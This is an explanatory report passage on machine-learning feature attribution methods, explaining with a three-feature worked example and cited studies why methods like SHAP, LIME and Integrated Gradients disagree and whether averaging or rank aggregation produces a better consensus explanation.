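# Combining disagreeing feature attribution methods into a consensus explanation

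## What are feature attributions, and why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. A method takes a model and one input and returns an attribution, which is a list of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The features might be income, debts and years of credit history in a credit model, pixels or patches of pixels in an image classifier, or words in a text classifier. A positive score means the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means it pushed the output down.

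Attributions matter most when a model is too complicated to read directly but someone must still explain its decisions. A doctor may want to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks those reasons by their attribution scores.

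Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two of them applied to the same model and input will often return different scores, sometimes with the features in a different order or with opposite signs. Some researchers respond by combining several methods' outputs into a consensus explanation. They average the scores, merge the rankings, or keep only the features on which the methods agree. Whether that is a good idea depends a great deal on why the methods disagree.

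### Ten common methods

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly from its current value. For images, the result is called a saliency map. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which turns the rate into an amount. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients, because raw gradients in deep networks vary sharply between nearly identical inputs.

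Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient calculation by discarding negative signals at each rectifier, a unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative, on the way back through the network. The pictures look clean, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which the pictures looked much the same after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. It takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, uses them to weight that layer's feature maps, and adds the maps into a coarse heat map of the regions that raised the score for one class.

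Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent": a black image, a row of zeros, the average of the training data. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline b to the input x in a straight line, accumulates the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

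Here f is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. DeepLIFT reaches the same total in one backward pass. It compares each unit's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back layer by layer.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP can work from the model's outputs alone. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. LIME switches off random sets of features, runs the model on each altered input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, as its scores. If the features are switched from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time,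 a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order. With d features there are 2^d combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the values. KernelSHAP, for example, samples combinations and fits a weighted regression, which makes it LIME with a particular choice of weights.

### One model, two attributions

A three-feature model is enough to make these methods part company:

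f(x1, x2, x3) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3

The output is 1.4 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). The first term has a ceiling, much as once either of two payslips has proved an applicant's income, the other adds nothing.

Gradient times input multiplies each input by its gradient at (1, 1, 1). There, x1 + x2 equals 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in x1 or x2 doesn't affect the output and both gradients are 0. The gradient for x3 is 0.4. Every input value is 1, so the attributions are (0, 0, 0.4).

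Occlusion sets one feature at a time to 0 and measures how much the output falls. With x1 at 0, the first term is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1, so x1 scores 0, and by symmetry so does x2. With x3 at 0, the output falls from 1.4 to 1.0, so x3 scores 0.4. The attribution is again (0, 0, 0.4), denoted A.

Integrated Gradients integrates the gradients along the points (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. On this path x1 + x2 equals 2α, so the sum reaches the ceiling at α = 0.5. The gradient for x1 is 1 before that point and 0 after it, which gives an integral of 0.5. Multiplying by the change in x1, which is 1, gives x1 an attribution of 0.5, and the same calculation gives x2 0.5. The gradient for x3 is 0.4 along the whole path, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

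For Shapley values, only the order of x1 and x2 matters. In half of all orders, x1 comes before x2 and raises the output by 1. In the other half, x2 has already raised the output by 1, the most the two can add together, so x1 adds nothing. x1 and x2 therefore average 0.5 each, and x3 always adds 0.4. The result is again (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which we call B.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
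| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

All four calculations are correct. A is appropriate for finding how the prediction would change if one feature were removed and the others stayed, and B for dividing the whole rise from 0 to 1.4 among the features. B does not mean that removing x1 alone would lower the prediction by 0.5, because removing it would change nothing. Nor does A mean that x1 and x2 are irrelevant, because removing both would lower the prediction by 1.0.

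The methods within each pair agree on this input but not in general. At (0.9, 1, 1), removing x2 lowers the output by 0.1, so occlusion gives x2 a score of 0.1 while gradient times input still gives 0. LIME can give scores close to either pair's. If the fit gives equal weight to all eight on/off patterns, the coefficients are exactly B. As the weighting concentrates on patterns close to the original input, the scores for x1 and x2 shrink towards zero. Methods can also disagree when the function has no sharp corner like the one in this example. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

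Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRANITE* why occlusion and Shapley values differ in general. They distinguish a feature's pure effect (add it alone to the baseline), its partial effect (the Shapley value) and its full effect (remove it from the complete input, as occlusion does). For x1 these are 1, 0.5 and 0. They prove that when absent features are treated the same way, such differences come entirely from interactions, the parts of the output that depend on several features jointly. In the example, x1 and x2 would each add 1 alone but add only 1 together, so their interaction is −1. The pure effect leaves out that −1, the Shapley value assigns half of it to each feature, and occlusion assigns all of it to each. Since x3 interacts with nothing, every method in the table gives it 0.4.

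Methods also disagree because they treat absent features differently. Sarpong and Commey show this with the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only x2 has changed. When features are correlated, there is also a choice between filling in an absent feature with typical values from the whole population and using only values that are plausible given the other features. The two choices produce different scores even for a feature that enters the model linearly.

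### Measuring the disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began by asking 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they count as disagreement. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, since LIME outputs the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP outputs shares of a predicted probability. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

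The team based six measures on those habits. Feature agreement, or top-k overlap, is the fraction of the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, that two attributions share. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both attributions give it the same sign. Rank agreement instead requires the feature to hold the same position in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same sign and position. Spearman's rank correlation compares whole orderings and runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

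In the example, A ranks x3 highest and B ranks it lowest. Their top-1 overlap is 0, they agree on the order of only one of the three feature pairs (both tie x1 and x2), and their rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, even though both attributions are right about the model.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. The COMPAS dataset describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a loan dataset with twenty features, and still more on news text, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs.

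On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a top-k overlap of 0.95. When the features were single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. So the size of the features matters, though the two comparisons also involve different methods.

The gradient methods formed two groups on the tabular data. Plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group. Different units probably explain some of the disagreement, since the gradient for income is output per dollar, whereas gradient times input is an amount of output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already distinguished attributions that describe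 slopes from attributions that describe contributions, and advised against comparing the two.

More recent studies are narrower but found similar results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports credit-risk experiments in which SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features over the whole dataset but only 1 of their top 3, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. The rank correlation on the shared features (Kendall's τ, which compares the number of feature pairs ranked in the same order with the number ranked in the opposite order) was 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only eight features. Closely related methods agree much more. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between the rankings of sleep-recording channels by DeepLIFT and by GradientSHAP, a gradient-based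 estimator of Shapley values.

People have little guidance for resolving these conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of attributions for COMPAS predictions and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Faithfulness and stability

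For most real models, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers can't check attributions against it. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) names this as the main obstacle to evaluation. Researchers instead test faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does with the input, indirectly, usually by altering the input and observing the output.

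Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, is the most explicit of these tests:

INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

φ is the attribution and I is a random perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature. The product I·φ, the sum of each amount times that feature's score, is the change in output that the attribution predicts. The bracket f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that actually happens. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so lower is better.

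Which attribution has the lower infidelity depends on the perturbations one averages over. Suppose the perturbation I removes one feature of the example at a time, each with equal probability. A predicts all three changes exactly and has an infidelity of 0. B predicts a drop of 0.5 for x1 and for x2, though removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so its infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. If I instead removes all three features at once, the output falls by 1.4. B predicts exactly that and scores 0, while A predicts 0.4 and scores 1. More generally, Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to single features make the gradient the optimal attribution, removing single features makes occlusion optimal, and a particular distribution over sets of features makes Shapley values optimal (for occlusion and Shapley values, after multiplying the optimal scores by the input).

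Deletion tests use only the ranking of features, not the predicted amounts. They remove the top-ranked features and measure how far the output drops, either for a fixed number of features (comprehensiveness) or step by step as a curve. Insertion tests instead restore features to a blank input. In the example, deleting one feature favours A, because removing its top feature, x3, lowers the output by 0.4, and removing B's top feature, x1, doesn't lower it. Deleting two favours B, because removing x1 and x2 together lowers the output by 1.0, but removing x3 with either of them lowers it by only 0.4. An input with features removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in output may reflect how unusual the input is more than how important the missing features are. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the model after each removal, which takes a lot of computation.

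Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency (how much of the output survives when only the top features remain) can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that better measurement would not remove this disagreement, because an attribution has no fixed meaning of its own and each test interprets it differently. A claim that a consensus explanation is more faithful should therefore specify the test and the perturbations used.

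Stability is a separate property. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define average sensitivity as

μ_A(x) = ∫ D(φ(x), φ(z)) P(z) dz, over z in N(x)

N(x) is the set of data points within a chosen radius of x that receive the same prediction, D is a distance between two attributions, and P weights the neighbours. The measure is the average distance the attribution moves when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. A related measure, max-sensitivity, takes the largest movement instead of the average. When x1 in the example rises from 1 to 1.1, gradient times input does not change, while Integrated Gradients shifts to about (0.52, 0.48, 0.4). Lower sensitivity is better, but only alongside some check on faithfulness, because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, an attribution that returns the same numbers for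 every input has a sensitivity of zero.

### What counts as combining methods

The literature uses "aggregation" and "averaging" for several easily confused operations. This report is about combining the attributions that different methods give for one model and one input, for instance by taking the mean of a LIME, an occlusion and an Integrated Gradients attribution.

Reruns of a single method can also disagree, because LIME and most SHAP estimators draw random samples and their scores change with the random seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measures that variation with top-k overlap and with rank-biased overlap, a similarity score for ranked lists that gives the top positions more weight. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls the variation a "seed-noise floor" and compares every other change in SHAP and LIME scores against it. Comparisons between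 methods need the same baseline, since part of any measured disagreement may be sampling noise. As we average more reruns of a sampled Shapley estimate on the example, the result approaches B, because every run estimates B. Averaging occlusion with Shapley values does not work this way, because the two methods have no common target value for x1. Whether methods share a target therefore matters a great deal when combining them.

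One can also average over neighbouring inputs, which makes a single method's explanations steadier without using a second method. SmoothGrad does this with gradients, and Bhatt and colleagues' AVA does it with Shapley values, combining the explanations of an input's nearest neighbours.

Finally, one can apply the same method to several trained models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the SHAP rankings of five different models had an average top-10 overlap of 0.86 and a Kendall's τ of 0.78. Between SHAP and LIME, the overlap was 0.80 and τ was 0.43. On that dataset, changing the model altered the feature order less than changing the attribution method did.

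## Does averaging several attributions reduce error?

The simplest way to combine several attributions is to average them. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, borrowed the idea from ensemble learning, where the average of several models' predictions usually has a smaller error than a typical single model. They reasoned that if attribution methods make different mistakes, some of the mistakes should cancel. They offered a short proof, two averaging formulas and experiments on image classifiers.

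### The procedure

Some attribution methods return negative scores and others, such as Grad-CAM, don't, so one has to decide how to handle them before averaging. Rieger and Hansen kept only the positive scores in their ImageNet experiments, after checking that this made a negligible difference to their tests. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image classifiers, takes absolute values, so a feature that lowers the output counts as much as one that raises it. *MESD* (2026), a fairness metric that averages SHAP and LIME, keeps the signs. The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. If a credit model outputs the probability of approval, the negative scores are the reasons for a refusal, and a lender who dropped them could not explain it. A drawback of keeping signs is that a positive score from one method can cancel a negative score from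 another.

The next step is to put the scores on a common scale. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) shows that without this step, the large values from one method, PolyCAM, dominate the average, and the small values from another, SmoothGrad, have little effect. Rieger and Hansen divide each attribution by its total, so that its scores sum to one. This is safe only because they have already removed the negative scores. Otherwise, scores of 0.5 and −0.4, which total 0.1, would become 5 and −4. *MESD* avoids the problem by dividing by the sum of the absolute values.

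Then comes the averaging. With J methods, where φⱼᵢ is the normalised score that method j gives feature i, the simple average is

AGG-Meanᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ φⱼᵢ

The disagreement-penalised average is

AGG-Varᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ φⱼᵢ / (σᵢ + ε)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's scores across the methods, and ε is a constant that keeps the result from becoming very large when the methods agree almost perfectly. Since σᵢ + ε is the same for every method, AGG-Var is AGG-Mean with each feature's score divided by σᵢ + ε, which lowers the relative importance of features on which the methods disagree.

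In the three-feature example, A = (0, 0, 0.4) and B = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Scaled to sum to one, they become (0, 0, 1) and (0.357, 0.357, 0.286), and AGG-Mean is (0.179, 0.179, 0.643). The standard deviations are 0.179 for x1 and x2 and 0.357 for x3. With a tiny ε, AGG-Var is about (1, 1, 1.8), or (0.263, 0.263, 0.474) after rescaling, so the penalty cuts x3's share by about a quarter.

In Rieger and Hansen's experiments, however, ε is large enough that AGG-Var differs only mildly from AGG-Mean. They tried setting ε to 1, 10 and 100 times the average σ over the whole dataset and chose 10. At that setting, a feature with average disagreement is scaled down by only 9% relative to a feature on which all methods agree. If we treat the example as the whole dataset and apply the same rule, x3's share is 0.627, compared with 0.643 under AGG-Mean.

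### The choice of normalisation

Normalisation sounds like housekeeping, but it can decide the result. The table below averages A and B after five different treatments.

| Treatment | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.4) |
| Divide by the sum | (0, 0, 1) | (0.36, 0.36, 0.29) | (0.18, 0.18, 0.64) |
| Divide by the root mean square | (0, 0, 1.73) | (1.07, 1.07, 0.85) | (0.53, 0.53, 1.29) |
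| Stretch to run from 0 to 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the first three rows x3 scores highest, by very different margins. In the fourth, all three features tie, because rescaling B to run from 0 to 1 turns its smallest score, x3's 0.4, into 0, as if x3 did nothing. In the last row every feature scores zero. B's mean is 0.47, so subtracting it makes x3's score negative, even though x3 raises the output whichever method we use. A three-feature input exaggerates these effects. A heat map with thousands of pixels usually has a minimum and a mean close to zero, so subtracting them changes the scores much less, though subtracting the mean can still, in principle, make a positive score negative. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022)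 recommends the root mean square because it subtracts nothing, so zero still means "no contribution".

A and B both give x3 a score of 0.4, but after the normalisation in the second row, x3 is the feature they disagree about most, and AGG-Var penalises it most heavily. This happens because A's scores total 0.4 and B's total 1.4. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give scores in units of the model's output, so it may be reasonable to average those three without normalising. A plain gradient is a slope, so its scores need rescaling first.

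Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) compared three normalisations in *NormEnsembleXAI*. They applied twelve attribution methods to ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 500 photographs from 50 classes that came with object outlines. Normal standardisation is the last row of the table above, except that they computed the mean and standard deviation over all the images. Robust standardisation subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, which makes it less sensitive to extreme scores. Second-moment scaling only divides, as in the third row. They then combined the twelve maps by taking the average, the maximum, the minimum or the score with the largest absolute value.

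They ran five tests. Pixel-flipping is a deletion test, and lower is better. Random logit measures how similar the explanation stays when one asks about a different class, and lower is better because a good explanation should depend on the class. The local Lipschitz estimate measures how fast the explanation changes as the input changes, and lower means more stable. Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the score. The pointing game records how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. These are the results for averaging:

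| | Pixel-flipping (lower is better) | Random logit (lower) | Local Lipschitz (lower) | Sparseness (higher) | Pointing game (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the single methods | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.720 |
| Average, normal standardisation | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.790 |
| Average, robust standardisation | 0.061 | 0.344 | 1.064 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Average, second-moment scaling | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.469 | 0.790 |

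Normal standardisation and second-moment scaling perform similarly, and both beat the typical single method on every metric except sparseness. Second-moment scaling looks like the safer default because it cannot flip the sign of an attribution. Robust standardisation is worse than the typical single method on pixel-flipping, stability and the pointing game. The researchers attribute its instability to the median and interquartile range, which do not vary smoothly with the input.

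Taking the maximum instead of the average gave almost the same pixel-flipping score (0.022 with either of the two better normalisations). But the random logit score was 0.58 or 0.59, so the map barely depended on which class it was meant to explain.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also compared their averages with two more elaborate combinations. One weights each method by its stability and its consistency across models. It did about as well as plain averaging but took 49 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1. The other trains a regression to predict the objects' outlines from the attributions. It had the highest pointing-game score, 0.81, but its pixel-flipping score was about 0.10, twice as bad as the typical single method's. Its maps also tended to highlight the centre of the image and fade towards the edges. Photographers tend to put objects in the centre, so the regression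 seems to have learned a pattern in the photographs instead of something about the model.

On each of the five tests, at least one of the twelve single methods did better than the averages, but the method varied from test to test and the advantage was clearly visible only on sparseness. Averages are less sparse because they give some score to every feature that any of their members scores. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which each put everything on one feature. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), splits the score evenly, so it has the highest complexity possible with two features. They therefore propose algorithms that move between the individual attributions and the average and keep a step only if the complexity falls.

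### What the proof proves

Rieger and Hansen's proof starts by supposing that a true attribution t exists for the input. Write φⱼ for method j's attribution, φ̄ for the average of all J of them, and ‖u − v‖² for the sum of the squared differences between two attributions. Method j's error is φⱼ − t, and we can split it in two by going through the average:

φⱼ − t = (φⱼ − φ̄) + (φ̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives

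‖φⱼ − t‖² = ‖φⱼ − φ̄‖² + ‖φ̄ − t‖² + 2(φⱼ − φ̄)·(φ̄ − t)

Now average over the methods. The last term vanishes, because φ̄ − t is the same for every method and the differences φⱼ − φ̄ average to zero. What remains is

(1/J) Σⱼ ‖φⱼ − t‖² = ‖φ̄ − t‖² + (1/J) Σⱼ ‖φⱼ − φ̄‖²

In words, the methods' mean squared error equals the squared error of their average plus their spread around that average. The spread can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the methods' mean squared error, and it is smaller unless all the methods return identical scores. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity for ensemble learning in the 1990s, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses it to explain why averaging the forecasts of several AI models works.

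Suppose B is the truth in the example, using the versions that sum to one. A's squared error is 0.357² + 0.357² + 0.714² = 0.765, and B's is 0. Their mean, the typical method's error, is 0.383. The average, (0.179, 0.179, 0.643), has an error of 0.191, and the spread is also 0.191, so the identity holds. Averaging halves the typical method's error but does worse than using B alone.

The identity implies that the average beats the best method exactly when the spread is larger than the gap between the typical error and the best error. In the example the gap is 0.383 and the spread is only 0.191, so the best method has a lower error than the average. If two methods have the same error but give different attributions, the gap is zero and the average always beats both. Averaging therefore suits methods of similar quality. Rieger and Hansen say their normalisation reflects the assumption that all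 the methods are equally good estimators.

The proof also doesn't show whether t is a sensible target. The spread depends only on the methods' outputs, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) notes of the corresponding term for ensembles of models, so the guaranteed gain is the same whatever we call the truth. If A is the truth instead of B, the average's error is again 0.191. If the truth is (1, 0, 0), which gives x1 all the credit and is plainly wrong about this model, the typical error is 1.311 and the average's is 1.120, which is again an improvement of 0.191. A and B are correct answers to two different questions, so it isn't clear that there is a single truth to choose.

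The apparent size of the gain also depends on squaring the distances. Bhatt and colleagues use the triangle inequality to prove a similar bound for plain distances, in which the average's distance to the optimal explanation is at most the mean of the methods' distances to it. In the example with B as the truth, A's distance is √0.765 = 0.875 and B's is 0, so the mean distance is 0.437. The average's distance is √0.191, which is also 0.437, so there is no gain. The improvement in squared error arises in this example only because squaring penalises one large error more than two medium ones. Bhatt and colleagues conclude from their bound that aggregating does better than using one explanation function, but the bound supports only the weaker claim that aggregating does no worse, on average, than picking a function at random from the pool.

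They also show that there are natural centres other than the mean. The mean has the smallest total squared distance to all the methods' attributions. If distance is measured by absolute differences instead, the centre is the median of each feature's scores. A median limits the effect of a single extreme score, but it can also discard a correct minority. Suppose the pool is occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, whose attributions are A, B and B. The median is B. Replacing Shapley values with gradient times input makes the pool A, B and A, so the median is A. If B is correct, the median's squared error is then 0.765, which is worse than the three methods' average of 0.510, while the mean's is 0.340. The guarantee for the mean doesn't carry over to the median, and both the mean and the median depend on which methods are in the pool.

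The identity is specific to squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives versions for many other losses, but each loss has its own way of combining, and the arithmetic mean is the one for squared error. Infidelity is a squared error, and *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* proves an equivalent result for it. The identity doesn't apply to deletion tests, which aren't squared errors.

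### Shared error

The gain from averaging equals the spread, so if all the methods make the same mistake, averaging does nothing about it. Statistics has a standard formula for the cases in between. Suppose each of J methods is right on average about some feature, each has error variance v, and the errors of any two methods have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is Jv + J(J − 1)rv, with one variance for each method and one covariance for each ordered pair. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average:

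v × (1/J + r(1 − 1/J))

The average of seven methods with independent errors (r = 0) has 0.14 times the variance of a single method. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.6, it has 0.66 times the variance. Averaging a hundred methods at r = 0.6 only lowers this to 0.60, and no number of methods can bring it below r.

Correlation also strongly affects whether the average beats the best single method. The more correlated the methods' errors are, the closer the other methods must be to the best one in accuracy. Suppose one of seven methods is better than the other six. If the errors are independent, the average beats the best method as long as the other six each have less than eight times its variance. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, that limit falls to about 1.6 times.

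A bias that all the methods share is worse still, because averaging does not reduce it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which studies averaging attributions over many trained models, splits the mean squared error into the variance plus the squared bias, and notes that a large enough difference in bias between two features reverses their order. Suppose two features have true scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and every method underrates the first by 0.10. The average then ranks the second feature higher, and adding more methods with this bias makes it do so more consistently.

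We can't measure r, the correlation between methods' errors, on a real network, because that would require the true attribution. It is probably well above zero in Rieger and Hansen's pool, because all five methods they averaged (plain gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients) use gradients of the same network. SmoothGrad also agreed strongly with the plain gradient in Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data. Adding occlusion or LIME would probably reduce the correlation, but those methods measure something different from the gradient methods.

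### The ImageNet experiments

The proof doesn't cover deletion tests, so Rieger and Hansen's results on one are separate evidence. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scored each method with a test called IROF ("iterative removal of features"). The test splits the image into about 300 segments of similar neighbouring pixels and ranks them by mean attribution. It then paints over the segments one at a time with the dataset's mean colour, starting with the most important, and plots the fraction of the original class score that remains. The IROF score is the area above this curve, so it is higher when the class score falls early. The test removes segments because single pixels are so similar to their neighbours that removing one changes almost nothing.

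*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) reports the same single-method scores, measured on a hundred correctly classified images, and adds two baselines that use no information about the network. One removes segments in random order, and the other ranks them with an edge detector. The table combines the two sets of results. Its third row is the mean of the individual scores of the five methods that were averaged.

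| IROF score (higher is better) | ResNet101 | Xception | Inception | VGG19 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61.0 | 50.1 | 60.3 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Edge detector | 74.5 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| Mean of the five methods | 76.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |
| Best single method | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) |
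| AGG-Mean | 81.1 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| AGG-Var | 81.2 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 81.0 |

AGG-Mean beats the mean of its members by about 3 to 4 points on every network. It beats the best member by 3.3 points on ResNet101, 1.7 on Xception, 1.2 on Inception and 0.5 on VGG19, but on ResNet50 it only ties Guided Backpropagation at 80.9. The paper describes both combinations as surpassing every single method on every network, but this is true only of AGG-Var, which wins by 0.1 points on ResNet50. AGG-Var leads AGG-Mean by 0 to 0.5 points, about what one would expect from such a large ε.

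These results are better than the proof guarantees. Averaging also removes the need to pick a single method in advance, when one could easily pick a worse one because the best method changes from one network to the next. For example, Guided Backpropagation is the best method on ResNet50 and the worst of the five on Inception.

Still, the gains are small next to what the edge detector achieves without using the network. On Inception, the edge detector scores 11.2 points more than random order, and AGG-Mean adds another 8.4, of which 1.2 is its lead over Grad-CAM. It is also unclear how much of a one-point lead is noise. Rieger and Hansen report that all standard errors are below 0.05. If that refers to the table's 0–100 scale, every one-point gain is reliable. If it refers to the 0–1 scale on which they define the curve, the standard errors could be as large as 5 points, more than any of the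 gains over the best method, although comparing methods on the same images would remove some of that noise.

An appendix to *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* tests the claim on pairs of methods, using ResNet101. Rieger and Hansen report that, for every pair, the averaged map scored better than the two methods did on average. They confusingly describe the averaged map's IROF score as lower, though higher is better on that test, so this result deserves less weight than the main table.

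### Smaller datasets and human judgements

The advantage shrinks on simpler images. Rieger and Hansen trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The networks were 99.21% and 92.46% accurate. They switched to the Sensitivity-n test, which removes random sets of n pixels and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. They used a hundred random sets for each of a thousand test images, at fifteen values of n between 10 and 780.

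On FashionMNIST, AGG-Mean and AGG-Var did better than the single methods. On MNIST, AGG-Mean tied for first with Guided Backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen conclude that the combinations performed about as well as the best single method across the two datasets, and suggest that explanations are less uncertain when the task and the network are simple. That may be right, but SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did considerably worse than the other methods on these networks, and two weak methods out of five would lower any average. Rieger and Hansen also warn that the test is less reliable on MNIST, because it "removes" a pixel by painting it black, and black is itself information in a nearly black-and-white image.

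They also compared the heat maps with human judgement, using ninety images on which ten people had marked the parts they considered important. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional.

| Cosine similarity to human markings | VGG19 | ResNet101 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Other three methods | 0.47 | 0.42–0.45 | 0.45–0.49 |
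| AGG-Mean | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| AGG-Var | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Mean of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The paper describes the combinations as level with the best single methods, although AGG-Var is ahead on all three networks. Agreement with people is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a network may rely on parts of the image that people ignore. Still, the last row fits the error decomposition well. Averaging only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM beat averaging all five methods on every network, and beat AGG-Var on two of the three, presumably because the other three methods raised the typical error by more than they added in useful spread. Choosing that pair required knowing which methods were good, which an equal-weight average is supposed to make unnecessary. When later researchers tested the simple average with other pools of methods, it often did worse than the best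 single method.

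## How are rankings combined, and what do agreement sets keep?

Averaging scores requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the result. Rank aggregation avoids that choice by using only each method's ordering of the features, which a voting rule merges into one. It can therefore combine methods whose scores are in different units, such as the plain gradient and occlusion. An attribution with a few very large scores also has no more influence than any other.

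Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 0.50 and 0.49 end up one place apart, and so do scores of 0.50 and 0.01 if no other score lies between them. Most researchers rank by absolute value, which also discards the signs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives the example of the scores (0.1, −0.9, 0.3, −0.2), where the second feature ranks first although its score is negative.

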